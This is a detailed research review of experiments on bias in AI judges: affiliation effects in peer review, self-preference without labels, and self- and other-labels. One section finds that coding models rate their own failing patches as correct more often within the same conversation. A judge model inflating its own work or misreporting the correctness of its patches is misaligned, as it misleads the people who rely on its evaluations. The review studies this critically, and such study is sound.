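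The studies disagree on whether a modest affiliation is worse than none. Howell and colleagues found that manuscripts credited to an author at a less prestigious university received fewer rejections than blind ones, and Shen and colleagues' averages show the same order. QwQ's reviews followed this pattern too, but both DeepSeek models mostly marked papers down when any affiliation appeared, and weak CVs lowered scores in Sajeva and Merialdo's study. Hiding the author would therefore help some unknown researchers and hurt others, depending on the model.

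### How journals and conferences use models in 2026

None of these experiments observed a real editorial decision, and the official uses of models are mostly narrower than the roles the experiments simulated. In August 2026, the American Economic Association announced a partnership with Refine to check papers for technical mistakes. Rousseau (2026), in *Annual Elections and Other Announcements*, told members that the association would use the tool only on papers that had been invited to revise and resubmit or were under serious consideration for an invitation. The tool won't judge a paper's importance or screen submissions in bulk. Authors receive its comments and choose which to address.

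On these terms, the output shouldn't decide acceptance, but it could affect it. Some papers will go through the check before the editor decides whether to invite a revision, and a serious error found then could influence that decision. Rousseau doesn't say whether Refine's tool is given the authors' names. An author's reputation has less room to influence a check for mistakes in a proof than a score for quality, although the lipogram experiment showed that a label can distort even a checkable claim.

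The Econometric Society has a similar arrangement. A post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Solve for the (Refine) equilibrium*, quotes Refine's announcement that both organisations use its "technical verification" in their publication processes. The announcement does not specify what information the tool receives or how editors use the results.

Conferences have also tried using models in other roles. In a randomised trial at ICLR 2025, a model gave reviewers feedback on their reviews, and 27% of them revised their reviews, according to Howell and colleagues. The model did not decide which papers to accept, and ICLR's reviewers work with anonymised submissions.

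Reviewers also use models on their own initiative, where the link to acceptance is more direct. Macharla Vasu and colleagues cite an estimate that at least 15.8% of ICLR 2024 reviews were written with a model's help, and that these reviews were associated with higher acceptance rates for borderline papers. The American Economic Review requires reviewers to disclose any use of AI and to choose tools that won't train on the manuscript. Those rules protect confidentiality, but a reviewer who uploads the manuscript with its title page still gives the model every name and affiliation listed there.

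Journals could give reviewers an AI assessment of each manuscript. Gans (2026), in *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review*, warns that two reviewers who read the same assessment may repeat its errors and miss what it misses, and argues that giving it to only one of them can work better. By the same reasoning, if the model saw the authors' names and their prestige biased its assessment, that bias could reach both reviewers, and the editor might mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

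## Do models favour their own writing when nobody tells them whose it is?

A judge can favour its own writing even when the prompt contains no label. Any experiment that tells a judge "you wrote this" has to allow for that preference, and what the result means depends on where the preference comes from. If the judge already recognises its own text, the blind condition isn't blind, and a true self-label adds little. If the judge favours familiar wording, the label is a separate influence. If the judge's own answer is better, rating it higher is correct.

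Researchers have tested each of these explanations, along with the possibility that the judge is guessing. When they control for these, much of the self-preference found in earlier studies disappears, and what remains is mostly in the stronger models.

### Does the judge recognise its own text?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarise 1,000 news articles from each of two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. They then showed each model its own summary next to one by another model or a person, and asked in separate prompts which summary it had written and which it preferred. They ran every comparison in both orders and averaged the results, because switching the order reversed 25% of GPT-4's preferences and 89% of Llama 2's.

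GPT-4 identified its own summary 73.5% of the time. Llama 2 could tell its summaries from human ones but not from the other two models' summaries. Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 (trained them further) on examples drawn from 500 articles, and both models' accuracy rose above 90%. The fine-tuned versions that recognised their own summaries better also preferred them more strongly, and the relationship was roughly linear.

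That correlation is the main evidence that models favour their own text because they recognise it, but the correlation could have other explanations. As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained some versions on unrelated tasks, such as picking the summary with more vowels, and the scores of these versions fell on the same trend line. They read this as ruling out a side effect of fine-tuning. It could equally mean that any training that makes a model more decisive moves both scores away from 50%. They also had no independent measure of the summaries' quality, and they call their evidence initial.

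A judge asked which text it wrote might also answer by picking the one it thinks is better. In *Self-Generated Text Recognition*, St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues (2026) found this in tests of up to 21 models. The models were good at identifying their own text when the other text came from a much weaker model, but when it came from a much stronger one, they often picked that text as their own. In pairwise tests, differences in how often models preferred their own text accounted for 61% to 89% of the differences in how well they recognised it, depending on the kind of text.

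Quality doesn't fully explain how models recognise their own writing, because 17 of 23 model configurations did so clearly better than chance against a rival of equal standing, at least in the easiest format, where they saw two texts side by side. The format makes a large difference, since a second text gives the model something to compare. When *Know Thyself?* (2025) asked ten models which of the ten had written a single text, they did little better than the 10% expected from guessing.

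St. Amand and colleagues also trained models to recognise text and then used them as judges. When the models were trained to recognise their own text, GPT-OSS 20B ranked its own up to 0.76 places higher and Qwen 3.0 30B up to 0.45 places higher, while Llama 3.1 8B mostly ranked its own lower. When GPT-OSS was trained to claim Qwen's text as its own, it ranked Qwen's text 1.14 places higher.

The last result shows that researchers can change which text a judge prefers by training it to identify a different text as its own. But the training may have taught the model to pick a certain style whenever it is given two texts, whatever the question. The effect was largest when the training format most resembled judging, which fits that explanation. So recognition can probably produce self-preference, but these experiments don't show that it does so in judges without such training.

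### Does the judge prefer familiar wording?

A model can favour its own style without identifying the author. The usual measure of familiarity is perplexity, which is low when a model finds each word of a text easy to predict. For a text of N tokens (words or pieces of words),

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token | everything before it))

If a model gave every token in a text a probability of one in four, the text's perplexity would be 4. A model's own text tends to have low perplexity for that model because it consists of tokens to which the model gave high probability.

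Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They sorted pairs of answers by the difference in perplexity and compared the judges' choices with the human votes. Four of the six open models favoured the lower-perplexity answer more than people did. In those four, the pattern was similar whether or not the judge had written one of the answers, which suggests that familiarity mattered more than authorship.

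One of the four models, OpenAssistant's, tended to underrate its own answers, so favouring familiar text doesn't always lead to self-preference. The perplexity test also left out GPT-4, which had the largest self-preference in the study, because its probabilities weren't available.

GPT-4's result also depends heavily on the human votes. When people preferred GPT-4's answer, GPT-4 agreed in 1,852 of 1,960 cases (94.5%). When they preferred the other answer, it agreed in only 118 of 278 (42.5%). Wataoka and colleagues measure bias as the difference between these rates, 0.52. But people preferred GPT-4's answer in 88% of these pairs, so even a small share of mistaken votes would make up a large part of the 278. If 5% of all votes were mistaken, a perfect judge would get a bias score of about 0.36, so the human votes don't fully separate bias from quality.

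*From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that models made more confident predictions after reading their own text than after reading another model's. The difference persisted when all the models wrote as pirates or scientists. A model's internal predictions can therefore carry information about authorship that the model fails to report when asked. The experiment didn't test whether that information affects ratings.

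### Is the judge right about its own answer?

Quality is easier to control for when answers are either right or wrong. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) used mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming tasks (MBPP+). Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of the same seven models. When only one of the two answers was correct, a judge's preference for its own answer counted as legitimate if that answer was correct and harmful if it was wrong.

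Models that were better at solving problems favoured their own answers more, and this preference was mostly justified. When Qwen2.5-72B chose its own answer over another model's on MATH500 and only one of the two was correct, its own was the correct one 96.57% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time on MATH500 and 73% of the time on MMLU.

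The two MATH500 percentages are compatible because they have different denominators. Qwen2.5-72B was seldom wrong when a rival was right, so even a high error rate in those cases produced few errors overall. The 86% is therefore based on few cases, and a later rerun of this experiment had only 20 for that model.

Differences in quality can also make models seem biased towards their own writing on tasks with no single correct answer. In the blind part of *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), judges appeared to favour their own work until the analysis accounted for the work's quality and for two judges that barely distinguished good work from bad.

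Still, a judge may pick its own wrong answer for reasons other than favouring itself. A model that made an error solving a problem may repeat it when marking the answers, and would then accept the same wrong answer from any source. The problem may also be too hard for the model, so it guesses.

### Would it pick someone else's wrong answer just as often?

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. The correct answer on the other side stayed the same. If the judge favours the replacement just as often, its original choice gives no evidence of self-preference. For each question where the judge was wrong, they calculated

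excess = P(judge picks its own wrong answer) − P(judge picks another model's wrong answer)

and averaged the results. For tasks without a checkable answer, "wrong" meant that independent models had judged the answer worse than its rival.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a model judging its own answers against a rival's on 100 questions, where exactly one of the two answers is right, picks its own 70 times.

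| Comparison | Questions | Times the judge picks its own answer, or the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is right | 60 | 54 |
| Its own answer is wrong | 40 | 16 |
| The same 40, with another model's wrong answer in place of its own | 40 | 14 |

The judge's answer was right on 60 questions, so a perfect judge would have picked it 60 times. The 70% is therefore 10 points too high, although it is 20 points above an even split. Those 10 points are the 16 undeserved wins the judge gave its own answer minus the 6 deserved wins it missed.

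In the replacement test, the judge picked another model's wrong answer 14 times, so only 2 of the 16 undeserved wins may have depended on the answer being the judge's own. Allowing for quality and for guessing on hard items therefore reduces the apparent preference from 20 points to 2. With just 40 hard questions, even those 2 wins could be due to chance.

### How much of the measured bias is left?

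Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies, including those by Panickssery and Chen, with 37,448 comparisons in total. They report that uncertainty explains 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average. Their abstract seems to assign the 89.6% to the results that survived instead, but their table supports the first reading, because 89.6% is the average reduction across all the experiments except the four on news summaries. Including those would raise the average to about 93%.

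But the average hides large differences. The table shows some of the results, in percentage points.

| Judge and task | How often it picked its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 65.4% | 23.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, general instructions (AlpacaEval) | 43.5% | 22.9 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH500 | 54.1% | 20.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 48.1% | −1.5 |
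| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 21.4% | −3.8 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | −22.8 |

In about two-fifths of the experiments, the excess was zero or negative, which lowers the average and partly offsets the clear preferences elsewhere. Many judges retain none of their measured bias and a few retain a third or more, so we can't conclude that a typical judge retains a tenth.

The news summaries are the hardest results to interpret. GPT-4 favoured other models' inferior summaries more than its own, the opposite of what Panickssery and colleagues' account predicts. However, the other models, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.1 405B, were newer. Two summaries can both lose to a third without being equally good, so GPT-4 may have preferred the other models' summaries because they were better than its own.

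Roytburg and colleagues also ran a stricter version of the test on the three checkable tasks, using only replacements with the same wrong final answer as the judge's. This rules out the possibility that the judge favoured its own answer merely because it had made the same mistake twice. Eight of the eleven judges then showed no excess. The other three, all among the largest, are the strongest cases of harmful self-preference in the older models. Llama 3.3 70B kept an average excess of 13.5 points, Qwen2.5-32B 11.8 and Qwen2.5-72B 7.9.

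The new baseline also weakens the evidence for a proposed remedy, having judges reason before they decide. Chen and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they did this, but the benefit was inconsistent when Roytburg and colleagues applied their baseline. On MATH500, for example, Qwen2.5-14B's excess over the baseline was 18.4 points with reasoning and −2.8 without it.

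### Which claims hold up in recent models?

The models in those experiments are old by the standards of late 2026. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) tested eight newer models on 620 medical questions from practising doctors. Each model answered every question and then ranked all eight anonymous answers. The paper measured bias as how many places higher a model ranked its own answer than the other seven models did. All eight models favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places.

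The first two columns below are worked out from the published average ranks and win rates.

| Model | Its answers' average rank from other judges | Their average rank from the model itself | Published difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 4.7 | 1.7 | 2.94 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6 | 1.4 | 2.22 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 4.1 | 2.8 | 1.24 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen 3.5 122B | 6.6 | 5.9 | 0.73 |
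| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.7 | 4.0 | 0.68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 4.5 | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 7.0 | 6.7 | 0.32 |

Win rates alone would be misleading here because Claude Opus 5 ranked its own answer above 99.4% of its competitors, but the other judges also rated its answers highly. Comparing a model's ranking of its own answers with the other judges' ranking has limits too. The other judges already ranked Opus's answers about second, so Opus could not have favoured itself by more than about one place, and it came very close to that. Its smaller difference therefore doesn't show that it is fairer than GPT-5.6 Sol.

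Random ranking could explain the Qwen results but not most of the others. A judge that ranked answers at random would put its own at 4.5 on average, which is a better rank than the other judges gave Qwen's, so some randomness in the Qwen judges' rankings would look like self-preference. Random ranking would have moved the GPT and Claude models' answers down or left them about where the other judges put them.

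The preference also extends to a model's relatives. Ansari and colleagues found that judges ranked answers from their own family, meaning the two models from the same developer, 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did. They say this analysis can't separate a preference for the judge's own answers from one for its sibling's, but the two averages together allow a rough estimate. Let a be the advantage an answer gets from its own model over judges from other families, and s the advantage it gets from the sibling model. The family figure averages the two, and the 1.22 compares the model with seven others, one of which is the sibling:

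(a + s) ÷ 2 = 1.27 and a − s ÷ 7 = 1.22

This gives a ≈ 1.4 and s ≈ 1.2, so a sibling that didn't write the answer favours it nearly as much as the model that did. Recognising one's own text is therefore unlikely to be the main cause, unless models mistake a sibling's writing for their own. It seems more likely that shared training gives siblings a shared idea of a good answer. Showing the judges every author's name slightly reduced the effect, from 1.24 places to 1.15 on the same 200 questions.

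The best-supported claim is therefore that many recent judges rate their own family's writing higher than other judges do, even without labels. The evidence doesn't establish that they do this because they recognise the writing. It also doesn't establish that they are wrong to do it, at least on these medical questions, because the doctors' blind review of the answers is unfinished and a judge that disagrees with the other seven could be right. The evidence of harm is clearer for older models, but only a few of them still favoured their own wrong answers when these were compared with another model's identical mistakes.

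## What changes when a model is told that the text is its own?

A self-label presents the text as the judge's own work, and an other-label presents it as another model's. In the most careful comparison of the two, ten models released in 2025 and 2026 all scored the same material higher under the self-label, by an average of less than half a point out of seven. The difference was just as large when the label was false. Even without a label, a judge can be lenient about its own mistakes if it rates its work in the conversation that produced it.

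### Real names carry a reputation

Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, tested how labels naming the model that wrote a text affect evaluations by ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model wrote a short blog post for each of ten titles. All three then voted for the best post under each title and rated every post from 0 to 10 for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. The models judged the posts without labels, with true labels, and with two arrangements of false labels.

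The table shows two judges' votes in percent. The last column covers the second arrangement of false labels. Some entries are calculated from the published ones, since each judge's three shares add up to 100.

| Judge | Posts written by | No labels | True labels | False labels (name shown) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | ChatGPT | 45.3 | 31.0 | 60.7 (Claude) |
| Gemini | Claude | 42.7 | 57.7 | 18.7 (Gemini) |
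| Gemini | Gemini | 12.0 | 11.3 | 20.7 (ChatGPT) |
| Claude | ChatGPT | 43.3 | 40.0 | 56.0 (Claude) |
| Claude | Claude | 46.7 | 60.0 | 18.5 (Gemini) |
| Claude | Gemini | 10.0 | 0 | 25.5 (ChatGPT) |

Both judges voted for ChatGPT's posts more often when the posts were labeled as Claude's, and Claude's posts lost more than half their votes when they were labeled as Gemini's. The ratings changed much less, by at most 12% of the scale. Informativeness ratings changed most, and conciseness ratings hardly changed.

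The paper reports two of its results inconsistently. It gives the share of blind votes that Gemini cast for its own posts as 45.3% in one place and 12.0% in another. The 12.0% figure fits the other published changes, which would make 45.3% the share Gemini cast for ChatGPT. If so, true labels barely changed Gemini's vote for itself, although the abstract describes a collapse. In the first arrangement of false labels, 51.35% of Gemini's votes went to one set of posts. The paper describes these once as Claude's posts under Gemini's name and once as Gemini's posts under Claude's name. The figure would suggest self-preference under the first description and a preference for Claude under the second, so it can't support either conclusion.

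Even with consistent figures, a real name mixes two influences:

effect of name m on judge j = reputation of m + own-name bonus (only if m is j's own name)

True labels raised Claude's share by 13.3 points when Claude was the judge, 15.0 when Gemini was, and just over 11 when ChatGPT was. Gemini's and ChatGPT's reactions to the name "Claude" can reflect its reputation but not self-preference, so subtracting their average from Claude's figure estimates the bonus Claude gives its own name. That bonus is about zero, so what looks like Claude's self-preference may be the name's good reputation with all three judges.

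The same subtraction gives Gemini a bonus of about 7 points, because its name lowered its result by 0.7 points when Gemini was the judge, about 6 when ChatGPT was and 10 when Claude was. But a single title is worth 10 points, and ChatGPT and Claude had given Gemini so few votes that they could not have penalised it much more. Popov also uses real names, comparing file names that credit the judge's own family with file names that credit two rivals, so reputation can affect that result too.

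### Changing the judge's identity instead

A test can separate self-preference from reputation by keeping the names the same and changing the judge's identity. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) could do this because some models can't identify themselves when a program calls them directly. Called this way with no standing instruction about its identity, GPT-4o paired good and bad words with "GPT" and "Claude" almost evenly, matching the pattern of self-preference 51.3% of the time. The figure was 91.2% when the instruction said "You are ChatGPT" and 0.4% when it said the model was Claude. Models also favored "Kingo", an invented identity they could have learned nothing about in training, when it was assigned to them.

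Preferences can show easily in word pairing, so Lehr and colleagues had GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash rate job candidates who had praised one model or another, and security software and medical chatbots built on those models. Across the twelve published comparisons, switching the judge's identity changed the gap between the two options by an average of 0.31 points on a seven-point scale. As in a pairwise label swap, this change combines a gain for one option with a loss for the other, so the effect on each was about 0.15 points.

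The models may have shown this preference only because they were playing a role. Lehr and colleagues take it as evidence against role-play that an instruction to be neutral and unbiased barely reduced the preference. But a model playing the role of ChatGPT could also fail to be neutral, so the test doesn't settle the question. The ratings also concerned products and people associated with a model, not text the model had written.

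### A task without a writing style

To test labels on a model's own work, researchers need work that the judge can't recognise by its prose. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models select sentences from a shared pool instead of writing stories. They gave ten models 200 one-sentence story constraints, describing events, characters, settings and styles, and asked each model to choose the 20 most useful for a single story. Each model did this thirty times, for a total of 300 selections. The judges therefore saw only sentences from the shared pool.

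The selections still differed by model. The researchers measured the similarity of two selections by dividing the number of constraints in both by the number in either. Two random selections would share about 2 of their 20 constraints, for a similarity of about 0.05. GPT-5.5's selections averaged 0.405, which corresponds to 11 or 12 shared constraints, while Mistral Large 3's averaged 0.072. A simple classifier based on the five most similar selections identified the source model 50.7% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

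The same ten models then judged all 300 selections three times without labels. They scored each from 1 to 7 on originality, coherence, "dimensionality" (whether the constraints give one another meaning) and "tellability" (whether the story would have a point). Seven of the ten scored their own selections higher on average than other models' selections. Kimi K2.6 had the largest gap, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges also rated Kimi's selections highly. At the other extreme, Qwen3.6-35B scored its own selections 0.90 points lower than the others'.

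### Separating self-preference from quality

Chae and colleagues used a mixed-effects model, a statistical formula that divides each score into parts:

score = β₀ + βₛ × self + judge + selector + selection + error

Here β₀ is the overall average, and "self" is 1 if the judge made the selection and 0 if another model did. The judge term accounts for how lenient or harsh each judge is, the selector term for how well each model chooses, and the selection term for the merits of each selection. The error term covers the remaining variation. The model is "mixed" because it estimates βₛ as one fixed number but treats the judge, selector and selection terms as random draws around zero.

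Suppose the overall average is 4.5, a judge is lenient by 0.4 points, and its selections are 0.6 points better than average. The formula predicts that the judge will give its own selections 5.5 and average selections 4.9. If the judge gives those scores, βₛ is zero, even though it rates its own selections 0.6 points higher than average ones.

With all ten judges, βₛ was 0.181 points and statistically significant. Two of the judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, used two adjacent scores for at least 81% of their ratings on every criterion. A judge like this overrates weak selections, including any of its own, and the formula counts that as self-preference. Without these two judges, βₛ was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.05 to 0.06.

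Leaving out judges can distort a result as well as correct it, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the self effect differ between them. The average was again 0.181, but the interval now ran from −0.08 to 0.44, which includes both zero and an effect as large as the labels later produced. The estimated standard deviation between judges was 0.41 points, so some judges may well have favoured their own selections while others marked theirs down. The experiment therefore found no self-preference common to the judges, but it doesn't rule out self-preference in individual judges. It also can't show how the same judges would treat ordinary prose, where familiar wording could have an effect.

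### The same selections under two labels

In the second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired each judge's selections with selections by other models. They chose pairs that the judge had rated almost equally without labels, at most 0.25 points apart on average and at most 1 point apart on any criterion. Each judge rated forty pairs, one selection at a time, with the label in the prompt's opening sentence. The self-label was "your own selection" and the other-label was "another language model". Every selection appeared under both labels, so half of the labels were false. The table shows the average scores.

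| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

Reading across a row gives the effect of the label, and reading down a column gives the effect of the real source. A second mixed-effects model estimates both:

score = β₀ + β_L × label + β_A × actual source + β_LA × (label × actual source) + judge + selection + error

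The self-label raised scores by an average of 0.43 points (β_L). The real source had an effect of 0.02, as expected if the pairs were well matched. The interaction term β_LA, which would differ from zero if the label had more influence on selections the judge had really made, was −0.01. Neither the source effect nor the interaction was statistically significant. The self-label raised scores for dimensionality by 0.57 points, originality by 0.53, tellability by 0.32 and coherence by 0.29. The reputation of a company's model can't explain these increases, because the labels didn't name one.

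Chae and colleagues asked for a two- or three-sentence explanation with every score but did not count how many explanations mentioned the label, so it is unknown how often models acknowledge a self-label.

### Does the judge raise its own work or lower the rest?

A gap of 0.43 points could come from higher scores under the self-label, lower scores under the other-label, or both. Chae and colleagues compared each judge's labelled scores with the blind scores it gave the same selections in the first experiment.

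| Judge | Change under the self-label | Change under the other-label | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | +0.13 | −0.52 | 0.65 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | +0.18 | −0.44 | 0.62 |
| Kimi K2.6 | +0.15 | −0.39 | 0.53 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +0.08 | −0.27 | 0.35 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 | 0.34 |
| Grok 4.3 | +0.13 | −0.20 | 0.32 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 | 0.32 |
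| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 | 0.19 |

Six of the ten judges gave higher scores when told that the text was their own and lower scores when told that it was by "another language model". Claude and DeepSeek showed only the increase, and GPT-5.5 showed only the decrease. Averaged over all ten judges, the first label added 0.15 points and the second subtracted 0.28, so about two-thirds of the gap between the two labels is a penalty for work attributed to another model.

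Some of that penalty may come from the judges marking down AI work in general, as they did with Queneau's stories, because the other-label contains the words "language model" and the self-label doesn't. Adding the label "a person's selection" would help to test this. If the judges penalise anything that isn't their own, they should lower scores under that label too.

The split is also less certain than the gap. The labelled prompts opened by describing the selection as one made for writing a single story, but the blind prompt didn't. Any effect of that extra wording would shift both labelled scores in the same direction, which might be why Llama's fell under both labels. It wouldn't affect the gap between the labels, because both labelled prompts included it.

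### Research proposals

Chae and colleagues repeated the labelled experiment on full texts. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a uniform style. The judges then rated matched pairs on scales from 1 to 10. The self-label raised the overall score by 0.196 points, novelty by 0.244 and excitement by 0.206. It had no significant effect on expected effectiveness and lowered feasibility by 0.116 points.

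The drop in feasibility scores is small, but simple favouritism wouldn't produce it. The judges might associate their own ideas, or AI ideas generally, with being original and hard to carry out. The direction of the label's effect depended on the question, so an overall score can hide opposite effects on its parts.

### Code rated in the conversation that produced it

Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, compared a stated authorship label with a cue found in many real systems, the text's place in the conversation. A coding assistant often writes a change to a program, called a patch, and then answers a question about whether the patch is correct. The patch appears in the assistant's own earlier turn, so nobody has to say who wrote it.

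In the first test, models rated the security risk of flawed patches from 0 to 10 in a new conversation. The prompt attributed the patch to the model rating it, attributed it to another model, or named no author. A given model's average ratings typically differed by no more than 0.5 points across these prompts.

The conversation had a larger effect. For this test, Khullar and colleagues used real software problems from a benchmark called SWE-bench, whose automatic tests show whether a patch works. The judge rated each patch's correctness in one of three settings: in a new conversation, in the same reply in which it wrote the patch, or in answer to a follow-up message. They measured how well the ratings separated passing from failing patches with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals

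AUROC = P(passing patch rated higher) + ½ × P(both rated the same)

for one passing and one failing patch picked at random. A judge that guesses scores 0.5, and one that rates every passing patch above every failing one scores 1. If three passing patches get 8, 9 and 9 and two failing ones get 4 and 8, there are six possible pairs. The passing patch wins five and ties one, so the AUROC is 5.5 ÷ 6, or 0.92.

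Khullar and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.99 when the model rated the patch in a new conversation, 0.89 when it did so in the same reply, and 0.92 when it answered a follow-up. At 0.89, the model misorders about 11 in 100 pairs of a passing and a failing patch, compared with 1 in 100 at 0.99. The published chart shows that ratings rose more for failing patches than for passing ones. This must be the case for the AUROC to drop, because adding a point to every rating would leave the order unchanged.

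However, the same judge may not have produced all these figures. One passage gives 0.99 as the score for a model rating its own patches in a new conversation, so only the setting changes. Another attributes both 0.99 and 0.89 to Claude Sonnet 4, with 0.99 for patches by a different model. According to the chart's caption, GPT-5 rated its own code in one condition and Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's code in the other. A summary on the forum LessWrong, also titled *Self-Attribution Bias*, compares 0.99 for another model's patches with 0.89 for the judge's own. If the caption is right, some of the drop may reflect a difference between GPT-5 and Claude, but how much is uncertain.

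A further comparison by Khullar and colleagues avoids this problem. For each pair of judge and writer, they kept the patches the same and measured how much the judge's average rating changed when the patch moved from a new conversation into the judge's own earlier message. Ratings rose mostly when the judge had written the patch, and much less when the researchers had inserted another model's patch as if the judge had written it. One reader on LessWrong asked whether seeing the content twice could explain the effect, but repetition alone should have raised the ratings of inserted patches just as much.

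A model that checks its work in the conversation that produced it is therefore likely to miss some errors that it would catch in a new conversation.

### Standing by an earlier answer

Experiments with much simpler answers suggest why the conversation matters. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change of Mind*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) asked Gemma 3 12B which of two latitudes belonged to a city. They then asked again, usually adding advice attributed to a made-up second model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the prompt showed its first answer and 32.5% of the time when the prompt showed "xx" instead.

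When Kumaran and colleagues attributed the visible answer to another model, Gemma changed it 33.2% of the time, about as often as when the answer was hidden (31.3%). In this case, labeling the answer as another model's removed the whole effect of showing it. Gemma also wasn't just copying the visible answer. When asked to pick the even number, it changed its own correct answer 8.8% of the time, but changed a wrong answer inserted in its place 74.5% of the time.

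That last result could explain the pattern in Khullar and colleagues' study. A model may stand by an earlier answer only if it still looks plausible. Its own mistakes are likely to look plausible, since it made them, while another model's may not. The judge would then be more lenient towards its own patches even if it did not recognise them.

*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested leave errors in their own output that they correct when the same errors come from outside. Adding a word such as "But" or "However" after the error can prompt the correction, so the models have the knowledge but often fail to use it. The paper suggests that they learn this habit in training, because training texts rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. If so, the failure comes from how models continue a text, not from favouring its author.

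### Do the results conflict?

Chae and colleagues conclude that labels alone shift ratings, while Khullar and colleagues conclude that stated authorship doesn't reliably shift them. Their results differ less than these conclusions suggest. The next table converts each effect to a scale with a range of 10 points by dividing it by the original scale's range and multiplying by 10.

| Study and material | What changed | Published effect | On a ten-point range |
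|---|---|---|---|
| Chae and colleagues, story constraints | Self-label against other-label | 0.43 on a 1–7 scale | 0.72 |
| Chae and colleagues, research proposals | Self-label against other-label | 0.196 on a 1–10 scale | 0.22 |
| Khullar and colleagues, flawed patches | Stated author of the patch | Typically within 0.5 on a 0–10 scale | Up to about 0.5 |
| Lehr and colleagues, candidates and products | Stated identity of the judge | 0.15 on a 1–7 scale | 0.25 |
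| Saraf and colleagues, blog posts | Real model names | At most 12% of the scale | At most 1.2 |

An effect the size of the one on research proposals would fall well within Khullar and colleagues' half-point. They call stated authorship weak because they compare it with the larger shifts from the conversation. Chae and colleagues test whether the effect differs from zero, and 4,800 ratings are enough to detect a small one. Only the story constraints gave a clearly larger average effect, and a label can more easily influence a judgment of whether twenty sentences would make an original story than a judgment of how risky a known kind of security flaw is.

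The conversion has limits, because judges rarely use the whole scale. In Chae and colleagues' labelled experiment, for instance, dimensionality scores had a standard deviation of about 1.6 points, so the effect of 0.57 points is about a third of a standard deviation, which would be enough to reorder selections close in quality.

Debates between models show the opposite effect. In *When Identity Skews Debate*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had copies of the same model answer a question, read one another's answers and then answer again. The prompts marked each earlier answer as the model's own or a peer's. When the two answers differed on multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-32B adopted the peer's answer 60.8 percentage points more often than it repeated its own. Without the markers, the difference was only 2.4 points, so the markers had made the model defer to its peer.

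This needn't contradict the higher ratings under self-labels, because a debater, unlike a judge rating one text, has to respond to disagreement. Kumaran and colleagues' experiment showed both tendencies. When advice contradicted Gemma's first answer, the model switched 85.0% of the time if that answer was hidden and 39.2% if it was visible. Yet even with the answer visible, opposing advice lowered its confidence about twice as much as the adviser's stated accuracy justified. Which tendency is stronger may depend on the model and the task. Most of the models in Choi and colleagues' debates sided with the peer, but Mistral 7B more often kept its own answer on school mathematics problems.

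## How large and how steady is the effect in the models of late 2026?

In late October 2026, Popov ran label swaps on three current models: Claude Sonnet 5.5 from Anthropic, GPT-6.1 Sol from OpenAI and Gemini 4 Argon from Google. Changing only a file name typically moved the average score a model gave by 0.1 to 0.3 points out of 10. The change on a single text was often larger, and sometimes in the opposite direction.

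### One text under six file names

Popov's first study used four texts that Popov had written: an overview of junior chess in Wales, an assignment for a teaching certificate, a sample answer to an economics exam question, and an extract from a planned popular book. None had been online, so they couldn't have been in the judges' training data, whereas Queneau's stories might have been. Popov also chose texts of modest quality, which left room for scores to rise.

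Each judge scored each text for quality of writing under six file names. One was "Document.md", and the other five credited Sergey, Chen, ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, as in "Document_from_Sergey.md". The study repeated every combination 152 times, producing 10,944 scores.

Popov published comparisons between groups of names. The table uses them to work out each name's average effect against the plain "Document.md".

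| Judge | Sergey | Chen | Judge's own family | Two rival families |
|---|---|---|---|---|
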